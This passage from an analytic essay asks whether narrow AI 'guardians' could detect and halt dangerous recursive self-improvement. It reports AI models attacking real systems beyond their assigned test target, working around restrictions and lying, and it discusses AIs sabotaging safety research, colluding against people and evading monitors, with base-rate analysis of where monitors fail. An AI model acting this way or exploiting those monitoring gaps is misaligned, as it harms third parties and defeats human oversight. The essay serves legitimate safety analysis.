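Cotra considers this dependence extremely precarious. Developers are likely to train the protecting AIs much as they train the AIs they protect against, and if both are badly misaligned, they might cooperate against people. If one company pulled far enough ahead, every other AI might be too weak to restrain its AI. If that company were Anthropic, for example, people might have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude itself. Narrow guardians would avoid some of these problems, because a system that only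 counts chips cannot conspire with other AIs. But they also cannot patch the world's software or design vaccines, which is the work Cotra thinks the extra time should be used for.

### What would make the time worth having

According to Cotra, the plan can work only if there is a period, before AIs become uncontrollable, when they greatly help safety research. People must be able to see that period coming, and it must last at least six months or a year even without a dramatic slowdown. If AI went from a general breakthrough to superintelligence in days, there would be no time to use it for that research.

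Useful abilities also have to arrive early enough. An AI might be superb at making other AIs learn faster but bad at everything else, including safety research. After the alarm sounded, nobody would have an AI that could help for six months or more. The specialist might not be dangerous itself, but it could discover how to build an AI that was. As a partial remedy, Cotra suggests using the specialist to train AIs in the missing skills.

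The AIs must also do honest work, and people must be able to tell whether the work is honest. Carlsmith's main worries include AIs that sabotage safety research while doing other research well. Cotra adds that a misaligned AI would have similar reasons to do poor work on defences against biological weapons, since it might one day want to threaten people with those weapons.

Some critics think people must solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend, before they can safely use AIs to solve it. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 reply by Leahy and colleagues, who call using AIs first an "ordering error" and say the plan assumes the problem gets solved at some point without proposing how. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Guardians would still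 be of some use on that view, but the pause would have to be worldwide and last far longer than one company's lead.

The more practical reply is that delay changes little without a plan for using it. A company that pauses for three months, finds nothing it can fix and restarts the same AI has only postponed the danger. Some work benefits from any delay because it takes a long time whoever does it. Cotra mentions stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, and Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. But a short pause helps such work only if it was already under way when the alarm sounded.

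At least one recent head start had a definite purpose. In spring 2026, according to *Monday AI Radar 19*, a draft leaked from Anthropic said the company would give organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their software before other AIs with similar hacking skills arrived. The head start came from a staggered release rather than a guardian, but the plan specified who would use the time and for what.

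Cotra would like to gain time by slowing AI progress. If AI were about to go from automating its own research to vast superiority over people in one year, she would want that to take ten years or more, in small steps, rather than have a ten-year halt followed by a jump. A pause can also be partial, since a company can move any share of its AI labour from making AI more capable to making it safe.

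She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't move enough of their AI labour to safety work. A company might have AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people and assign 100 of them to safety. In a six-month pause, those 100 would do 50 person-years of work. If the company assigned half its AI labour instead, the same pause would yield 25,000 person-years, which the group of 100 would need 250 years to match.

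## The view that guardians would fail

Sceptics doubt that guardians would produce a pause for a company to use, at least against any subject dangerous enough to need them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a short version of this case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 11* cover the ways AI companies hope to make a superintelligence safe, and include a page titled *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They answer that it probably wouldn't help.

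### Clever enough and safe enough

Yudkowsky and Soares ask two questions about AIs that would read the thoughts of other AIs. Are the monitors smart enough to understand every trick that the monitored AIs may use, for instance to evade detection? And are they dumb enough that nobody needs to worry about the monitors betraying people themselves? They leave it at the questions, but the argument behind them seems to be this:

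1. A guardian can restrain a subject only if it understands the tricks that the subject might use against it.
2. A system that understands those tricks could play similar ones on people.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system wouldn't want to.
4. A system that could turn on people, and might want to, is too dangerous to use as a guardian.

It follows that any guardian clever enough for the job is too dangerous for it, and that any safe guardian is not clever enough.

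A remark about chess in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper supports premise 1. To predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at least as well as it did. By the same reasoning, a guardian that could predict all of a subject's tricks would have to be at least as good at tricks as the subject.

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) sets out the older claims on which Premise 3 rests. A very capable AI could have almost any goals, so it would not necessarily be benevolent. Most goals would also give it a reason to seek resources, as Omohundro argued. MIRI worried less about bad people building a self-improving AI than about nobody knowing how to build one with known, stable preferences. The builders of a clever guardian would have much the same problem.

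On the hopeful view, premise 1 is false because a chip counter can detect extra chips without understanding how the subject got them. But the counter needs a true reading, and the subject might falsify it. So a weaker form of premise 1 still holds. Someone has to understand how a subject could falsify each instrument's reading, though this could be the engineers who build the instrument rather than the guardian.

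Another reply denies premise 2, that a system able to see through tricks could also play them on people. The premise puts all abilities on one scale, so that a system good enough at watching is automatically good enough at scheming. Deep Blue is a counterexample. It could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else, and making it better at chess would not have made it any better at deceiving its owners. But Kasparov had to beat Deep Blue at chess, whereas a subject can get round a guardian by doing something outside the guardian's speciality. Preventing that takes either many specialists or one generalist, and premise 2 is much more plausible for the generalist.

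*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, in effect denies premise 3. It describes a future in which people first create AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, then direct these agents to solve the remaining problems of making AI safe. Such a guardian could be as clever as the job required, but it would not be narrow. Anyone who knew how to build it could build the subject the same way, and would then have much less need of guardians.

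A designer can also challenge premise 4 by letting the guardian report only "normal" or "alarm", as in the research cluster described earlier. The guardian could still betray people by reporting "normal" at a critical moment. Only a guardian with goals of its own would have a reason to do that, so the restriction is least effective against the guardians that most need restricting.

The dilemma is therefore strongest against guardians that must judge another AI's ideas or intentions. In the research cluster, it is a serious problem for the code auditor but a much smaller one for the chip counter.

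### More AIs and more points of failure

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that such schemes only make the set-up so complicated that people can no longer see where it fails. In their view, people who can't get good work out of one AI are unlikely to get it by adding more.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight one another, and they use a large chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This arrangement probably lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The comparison suits general AIs, which might collude with the subject once they had more to gain from that than from reporting it, but not a detector that compares two numbers, which has no goals that collusion could serve.

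The point about complexity does apply to guardians without desires. With guardians installed, the research cluster contains sensors, a log, four detectors, a channel for updating them, a rule for combining their alarms and a switch. The arrangement fails if the log, the rule or the switch fails. Suppose that each of these three works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three then work at the same time only about 86 per cent of the time. Adding detectors does not raise that figure, though it might make a company feel better protected.

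The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of AIs in which people check an AI slightly above their own level, which checks one slightly above its own, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubt that this would make the task easier, since people would have to make several AIs safe instead of one, which may be harder. The chain could break if one AI misjudged the next, and people would still need a trustworthy AI at the bottom.

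A cluster with a faulty log is no worse off than one with no guardians, unless having guardians changes how people behave. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that a research team with elementary confinement measures would think it had done its duty, and guardians could create the same false sense of security. The added danger also depends on what a guardian can do. One that only reads a log and reports adds few new ways for things to go wrong, but one that can rewrite the subject's code adds many.

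### Enforcement in a soft takeoff

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that enforcement "could not be left to just humans or narrow AIs", even in a soft takeoff, which would give the owners of narrow guardians years to improve them. They were assessing proposals to fit general AIs into society through law, property and trade. Some of these AIs might never adopt cooperative values, so the proposals would need strong enforcement to stop the unsafe ones from gaining significant power. But general AIs would eventually become very powerful even in a soft takeoff, and narrow enforcers would be too weak to control them. They thought the enforcers would have to be general AIs that reliably conformed to human values.

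They count an AI as having power, even if it gives no orders, when it does so much of a company's routine work that the managers depend on it. They expect such AIs to become ever harder to replace, even if the AIs stop obeying. A narrow guardian might correctly report that the AI running a country's payments was misbehaving, but the report would achieve nothing if nobody dared to switch that AI off.

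Sotala and Yampolskiy also give a reason to doubt that guardians would stay narrow. They expect increasingly autonomous systems to take over work where the stakes are high, opponents are active and decisions are urgent. They name fraud detection as a field that could plausibly use all the intelligence it can get, and guarding an AI is similar work. An owner whose narrow guardian kept losing would be tempted to install a more intelligent one, and would then face the dilemma again.

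Their conclusion is a good reason not to rely on narrow guardians to permanently police a world full of powerful AIs. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't stop one project before such a world exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that a global network of AIs might detect and prevent a takeoff at its start, but they meant general AIs that were already mildly superintelligent. They added that this would not help if most of the AIs in the network were unsafe.

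### Human reaction times and machine reaction times

Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI could grow in ability at a pace that seems fast to humans. He infers that strategies in which humans react to AIs by restraining or punishing them are unlikely to succeed in the long run. MIRI adds that the AI would become very intelligent before it ran out of quick improvements, such as better algorithms or more computing time.

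Taken literally, the thesis does not cover guardians that react at machine speed. Yudkowsky thought that the period of self-improvement before superintelligence might last years, months, days or seconds. He noted that even a second is potentially a long time for a machine, because a processor performs billions of sequential operations in that time, while a neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover from firing. A guardian on similar hardware can perform as many operations. The quick improvements that MIRI lists also require changes to code or access to more computers, which are among the easier things for a guardian inside the project to watch.

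Yudkowsky's paper is about how fast an AI might grow if nobody were deliberately holding it back, so he did not offer it as a case against guardians either. He asked readers to set aside whether effective monitoring could prevent an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, he feared, people would argue in circles, saying that an explosion doesn't matter because monitoring will prevent it, and that failed monitoring doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible. His analysis assumes a world without anything like the Turing Police, who hunt self-improving AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

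The thesis still applies to any arrangement in which a person has to confirm the alarm before anything stops. Even a fast, fully automatic guardian may lose if its subject is better designed. Yudkowsky ranks the ways of using computing power for minds, with more minds at the bottom, faster or larger minds above that, and better-designed minds at the top. One reason is that several slow processors running in parallel can't always do the work of a fast one, although a fast one can do theirs. Another is that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. If the ranking is right, a thousand fast guardians might fail against one better-designed subject.

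Yudkowsky presents the ranking as an informal impression, and it concerns intellectual output, which may not be what a guardian needs. Chimpanzees can't do physics, but two or three of them could stop a physicist from leaving a room. Whether weaker guardians would fail depends largely on whether guarding an AI is more like doing physics or blocking a door.

### A superintelligence and the AI that comes before it

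Many sceptical arguments are about a superintelligence that already exists. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe one category of expert opinion as the "extinction doctrine". Its supporters hold that nobody could keep or regain control of a superintelligence once it pursued goals incompatible with human ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an apparent consensus that external constraints might give people more time when dealing with less advanced AIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones.

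Someone can accept all of this and still expect guardians to work, because their job is to stop the subject from becoming superintelligent. When they should raise the alarm, the subject may be only one or two improvements ahead of a version that people could control, and it may not be especially clever. MIRI thought that an explosion might begin with fairly crude AIs, such as ones that rewrite themselves with genetic algorithms, which try many variations and keep those that score best. A program like that need not be planning any tricks, so premise 1 of the dilemma gives little reason to expect its guardians to fail.

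Sceptics can reply that guardians would have to keep succeeding for as long as the self-improving AI ran. If they catch 99 per cent of dangerous changes, and each change is an independent test, the chance that they miss at least one of a hundred such changes is about 63 per cent. One miss matters less if growth comes from a long series of small improvements, because guardians can let some through and still make the growth die out. But a single miss is enough for them to fail if one improvement can put the AI beyond their control. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people won't be able to learn by trial and error, which is much more plausible if one improvement can be decisive.

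The period in which the subject is only slightly ahead might also be very short. If self-improvement either stalls or accelerates rapidly, as Yudkowsky expected, guardians might see almost nothing for a long time and then have very little time to act.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, wrote in a 2018 essay that the disagreement is mainly about what will happen before superintelligent AI exists, rather than after. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to arrive later. Even Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because the book does not settle what will happen before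 anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

Some of the sceptics' arguments are purely conceptual. A guardian with fixed ability will eventually fall behind a subject whose ability grows without limit. A guardian as general and capable as its subject raises the same problem of trust as the subject does. Adding more detectors can't fix a flaw in a part they all depend on.

Whether narrow guardians would fail early enough for this to matter is an empirical question that depends on how their response time compares with the time between improvements, how quickly their detection rate falls as the capability gap widens, and how often several guardians miss the same event. It also depends on whether dangerous self-improvement leaves signs that a narrow system can detect, which Yampolskiy's later work on monitoring gives reasons to doubt. Even a correct alarm may not be enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares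 also ask what anyone would do after catching an AI cheating.

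## Could guardians act before the process outruns them?

Speed is the guardians' most obvious advantage, because software can check a log thousands of times while a person reads one line of it. Two simple models illustrate how much this speed helps. One calculates how much the subject's ability grows before the guardians stop it, and the other calculates how long the subject takes to outgrow them. Neither is a forecast, because both treat ability as a single number that grows smoothly, and nobody has measured such a number.

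### What a fast response is worth

Let T be the time in which the subject's ability doubles, and let r be the guardians' response time, which runs from a dangerous change to effective restraint. By the time the restraint takes hold, the subject's ability has grown by a factor of

2^(r/T)

A response time r of one day is realistic if an engineer has to confirm each alarm. If T is six months, the subject gains about 0.4 per cent during that day, which hardly matters. If T is a week, it gains 10 per cent, and if T is a day, it doubles. If T is an hour, it doubles 24 times and becomes about 17 million times as capable. If software makes the decision and r falls to one minute, the gain with T at an hour is only about 1 per cent.

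So an automatic response makes an enormous difference in a very fast takeoff and almost none in a slow one. It is also hard to achieve, because r includes the time needed to notice the change. In the research cluster described earlier, the pace detector waited eighteen hours for a third short gap between improvements, and a faster processor would not have shortened the wait. A detector of this kind always lets the subject make a couple of improvements before it reacts. The chip counter only compares two numbers, so it doesn't have to wait for a pattern.

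Real growth is also less smooth than in the formula. If each new version of the subject comes out of a training run that lasts months, its ability barely changes on most days and then jumps. That could help the guardians, because they would know in advance when to check, but it would hurt them if the jump were large and the new version started work before anyone had looked at it.

### How long a fixed guardian lasts

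Now suppose that the guardians never improve, and that they can cope with a subject up to G times as capable as they are. If the two start level, the subject passes that ratio after

T × log₂(G)

With a doubling time of three months and a tolerable ratio of eight, a guardian becomes obsolete after three doublings, or nine months. The formula doesn't include response time, so a guardian that reacts in a microsecond becomes obsolete on the same day as one that reacts in an hour.

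| Doubling time | Growth during a one-day response | Growth during a one-minute response | Time until the subject is eight times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 18 months |
| Two weeks | 5% | 0.003% | six weeks |
| One week | 10% | 0.007% | three weeks |
| One day | 100% | 0.05% | three days |
| One hour | about 17 million times | 1% | three hours |

The ratio of eight is arbitrary, and how large a gap guardians can tolerate is a separate question. But raising G from 8 to 64 only doubles their lifetime, from nine months to eighteen in the three-month case.

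Upgrades help much more. If the guardians' own ability doubles every four months while the subject's doubles every three, the gap takes 36 months instead of nine to reach a factor of eight. The company's staff could manage upgrades at that rate, but if the subject doubled every few days, they would have no time to build and test each new guardian. AI would have to do the upgrading, perhaps the same AI that the guardians were watching. The guardians would then be part of the recursive self-improvement, and the company could no longer assume that they were sub-critical.

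### The pace of AI-run research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) come closest to estimating T in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose many co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from an estimate that, every 4.5 months, better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and they count each halving as a doubling of software quality. Then they suppose that AIs do all the research, so better software means more or better researchers.

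Whether progress then accelerates depends on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort. It must be above 1, the same threshold as for k. They take their figures from an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns equal the average of these estimates, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

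In the two models, T would fall from 4.5 months to about two weeks. The system's gain during a one-day response would rise from 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent, which is still tolerable. The drop in a fixed guardian's lifetime would be more serious. One installed at the start would fall behind by a factor of eight in about ten and a half months, and one installed after 17 months would do so in about a month. If the same equation continued to hold, T would fall from two weeks to one day in roughly seven more weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that such equations break down at the extremes, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Even so, a company that waited to automate its response until humans were too slow might have only weeks to do so.

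The estimates are shaky. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent ranges extend below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the apparent effect of better software may be due to more chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the figure. It is also unclear how gains in training efficiency translate into ability, since halving the cost of training a model doesn't make it twice as capable.

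The calculation also assumes full automation, which has not happened. OpenAI published two reports on the subject in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varies widely by kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

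OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may partly reflect better delegation. The volume of work is also growing, and had reached 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, though an agent that runs for a long time isn't necessarily useful. People are still part of the process and slow it down. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced.

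Anthropic reports a similar trend on a different scale. One of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the share of AI research that AI performs. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

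These figures are about how much work AI does. The best evidence on how much faster the models are improving comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

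If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, much of it must come from AI helping with work that people still lead. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

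Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That seems a lot to conclude from a short run of data on tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is hard to see without the company's unreleased models, which is more useful for guardians. From public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no change in the trend, so a guardian that watched only public releases would have had trouble detecting the acceleration.

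Human review of these questions takes months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the July date. A subject with a doubling time of 4.5 months would gain about 77 per cent in that time.

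### Reasons to expect slower growth

Some writers doubt that the doubling time will keep falling. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. But resistance may grow too, because a system is likely to find the easy improvements first. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and intelligence rises by a roughly constant amount each month.

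Guardians would do well in such a world. A subject that starts at a capability of 1 and gains 1 each month takes one month to double, then two months to double again, then four, then eight. Staff who upgraded the guardians at a steady pace could keep up indefinitely. Benthall argues that Bostrom had no good reason to ignore the possibility that resistance rises in this way, but doesn't claim to have shown that it does. Researchers have tried to measure the same balance by estimating the returns to research effort, and the central estimates so far point to acceleration.

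Benthall also argues that a system can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. After that it has to get more chips or better data from outside. But these limits may be a long way off. Developers have kept finding software that needs less computing power for the same result, and an AI doing AI research can produce much of its own data by testing changes to itself. If Benthall is right, though, the guardians' job gets easier, because they can watch for extra chips and outside data.

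A more recent argument concerns the time that experiments take. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through a pool of ideas, of which a share p is worth testing. With probability s the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a given test is useful is then

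s + (1 − s)p

Suppose that one idea in ten is good. A brilliant researcher with s = 0.9 succeeds in 91 per cent of tests and an ordinary one with s = 0.1 in 19 per cent, so the brilliant one is about 4.8 times as fast. Even if almost every idea is bad, the brilliant researcher can't be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1). Intelligence affects which experiment a researcher runs next but not how long that experiment takes. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in the physical sciences, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

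The ceiling follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. The model assumes that nobody can design a quicker experiment or learn more from the same one, but good researchers do both. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. Some AI experiments are still slow. A leading company's training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this will slow progress. Researchers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by training more efficiently.

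Computing power may be the tighter limit. Chan and colleagues think it is an open question whether software alone could produce an explosion. They report that the available data suggest it can't if experiments need to grow in step with the largest training runs, but that it might if small experiments are a good enough guide to large systems. Work that AI does badly can also become the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, even an unlimited speed-up in coding can raise the total output of code only up to a fixed limit. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

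Together, these arguments make a doubling time of hours look unlikely as long as the process still involves people, long training runs and a fixed stock of chips. They don't rule out fast growth, though, and a doubling time of weeks is much harder to dismiss.

### Which doubling times would leave guardians useful

On present evidence, the doubling time is measured in months. METR did not measure whether the 4.5-month doubling time for efficiency has shortened, but if it had done so by METR's factor of 1.9, it would now be about ten weeks. Efficiency would then grow by about 1 per cent during a one-day response, so a guardian that only alerted an engineer would be fast enough. The guardian would fall behind by a factor of eight in about seven months, which leaves time to replace it. Guardians look useful at any doubling time longer than about a month, if somebody keeps upgrading them.

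If the subject's ability took between a week and a month to double, the pause would have to be automatic, because at the fast end the subject could gain a quarter or more of its starting ability over a long weekend. People could still investigate afterwards. Upgrading the guardians would be harder, since a guardian that wasn't upgraded would last only three weeks if the subject doubled every week.

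If the doubling time is less than a week, guardians could still stop the subject, but they could not keep supervising it. With a doubling time of a day, a response within a minute allows almost no growth, but the guardians are eight times weaker than the subject by the third day. They would be worth having only if they stopped the process at the first sign of growth this fast and people left it stopped. The exceptions are guardians whose task hardly gets harder as the subject improves, and the chip counter may be one of them.

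Guardians might also lengthen the doubling time. In Luuk's simulations of digital research, a very intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps needed outside authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because a compulsory wait causes a proportionally greater slowdown for an agent that wastes little time elsewhere. Suppose every new version of the subject has to pass a one-day check before it starts work, and each doubling takes ten versions. The doubling time then can't be shorter than ten days, however clever the subject is.

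Such a gate slows only the work that has to go through it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. Researchers used the chips for other models instead, and the computing power going to those models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. A check on one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

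Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a broader version of the gate. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. The subject would therefore have to wait for its guardians to catch up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures of this kind and published Anthropic's figures for one that Pachocki suggested, pretraining loss. This measure reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A subject that improved mainly in the second stage could become far more capable without coming any closer to a limit based on pretraining loss.

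## Could a narrow system recognise dangerous self-improvement?

Measures other than pretraining loss can also miss an improvement. A guardian can only react to the signals it receives, however fast it is, and ordinary AI research produces many signals that look like signs of dangerous self-improvement.

### Six signals and their harmless doubles

Guardians in a known project could use six kinds of evidence: computing use, test scores, changes to code or training, actions on outside systems, the monitored AI's written reasoning, and the activity inside its neural network.

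Computing use is the easiest sign to measure. A narrow detector can learn how many chips each team normally uses and for which jobs, and flag a job that nobody approved. But sudden peaks can be harmless, because engineers also cause them when they rerun a failed experiment or try fifty settings at once. A bigger weakness is that better software often lowers computing use. If the subject learns to train the same model on half the chips, the detector records only a drop in use, even though the discovery may be a major one.

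Test scores are closer to what people want to know, but they are noisy. If a version of the subject answers 70 per cent of a 500-question test correctly, chance alone makes that score uncertain by about two points either way, so a gap of less than about six points between two versions may be due to chance. Larger jumps can have causes other than greater ability. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or an engineer may have fixed a formatting error that made right answers count as wrong. Tests also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test.

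A detector that reads code changes can identify which files each change touches, how long it is and whether it alters the sensors, but none of this shows how much the change matters. A thousand new lines may only tidy up old code. Changing one line of the training method may make every later version learn twice as fast, though most one-line changes have no such effect.

Actions on outside systems look easier to recognise, because a detector can check each address the subject contacts against a list. Without a list, the actions can be ambiguous. In July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine, and a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. In one incident Claude Opus 4.7 took about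 1,800 actions against its assigned target, then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. Its behaviour during the break-in was much the same as in the legitimate exercise, and the instructions had not specified which systems it could attack.

The monitored AI's written reasoning may reveal a plan before the AI carries it out. A narrow detector can learn the words and phrases that tend to accompany bad behaviour, but an AI doing safety research will also use them regularly.

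A small classifier called a probe can learn which patterns in a network's internal activity, the numbers that pass through it as it works, go with a topic or a behaviour such as hacking. When Anthropic ran probes from its hacking classifiers over the actions in three of the incidents, each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps. Many of the flagged steps came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing what it had been told to do. The probes detected hacking, but they did not show whether anyone had authorised it, because that depended on facts outside the network.

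### Known patterns and departures from normal

A detector can match such signals against known patterns of danger, as antivirus software does with known viruses, or it can learn what is normal and flag departures from it.

Matching works well on dangers that people have already seen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real-time classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tried on the earlier incidents, but engineers had built them after learning what the models had done. Anthropic says its pre-release tests had not anticipated the incidents because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

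This method fails against a new kind of self-improvement because the detector has no pattern to match. A detector trained to recognise changes to the training method would miss an AI that got better by writing itself harder practice problems, or by changing how its copies share their notes. We should expect an AI that is good at research to find ways of improving itself that nobody has listed.

A narrow system that flags departures from normal could catch dangerous self-improvement, but it would also flag harmless research, since every promising experiment departs from normal. If the monitored AI tries a hundred new ideas a day, the system may raise a hundred alarms, and the dangerous idea will look much like the rest.

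The detector's definition of normal also has to change as the project grows, or before long it will flag everything. But if it keeps updating, it may come to treat steady growth as normal. Suppose it compares each week with the week before and raises an alarm at a gain of 20 per cent. A subject that gains 10 per cent a week never sets off the alarm, but is about 140 times as capable after a year. The detector can catch this by also comparing the subject with a fixed starting point, though people then have to decide how much total growth is too much.

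A narrow system can also miss dangerous actions because they look normal. Anthropic tested a classifier that checks each action before it runs and blocks those that seem harmful. It would have blocked 66 per cent of the actions in one incident and 55 per cent in another, but only 7 per cent in a third, where an unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts. The company suspects that this session looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block.

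The experts whom Goertzel and Pitt described couldn't agree on a test for when a narrow AI becomes general, so guardians can't simply watch for that event. The way abilities develop helps to explain the disagreement. In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) points out that the language model GPT-4 acquired skills such as programming and chess without explicit training for them. Some researchers reply that weaker forms of such abilities already existed in smaller models. If they are right, generality increases by degrees and any threshold for it is arbitrary. Otherwise, an ability may appear so abruptly that a detector would find no sign of it beforehand.

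### Ten dangerous actions in a million

When dangerous actions are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a project produces a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a guardian has a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It would flag about 10 dangerous actions a day and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

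Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A perfect detection rate would barely change the result, because it would add only one real alarm every ten days. The false alarm rate matters far more. It would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless actions, for half the alarms to be real.

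Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made this argument in 1999 about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

Ten in a million is an invented figure, but measured rates are of a similar size. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of an Anthropic report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives rates from the company's automated monitoring. The model worked around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses (100 in a million) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent (2 in a million). The true rates may be higher, since monitoring can miss cases.

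The search that followed the 2026 incidents involved even rarer events. Anthropic went through about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check. The scan could find transcripts that mentioned the internet, but Anthropic used a general model to judge what had happened in them.

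The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every action separately, while a dangerous run usually contains many dangerous actions. If each run has 200 actions and the false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, a harmless run sets off 0.2 alarms on average. A dangerous run in which the guardian flags half the actions sets off 100. Ignoring runs with fewer than ten alarms would therefore seem to remove nearly all false alarms.

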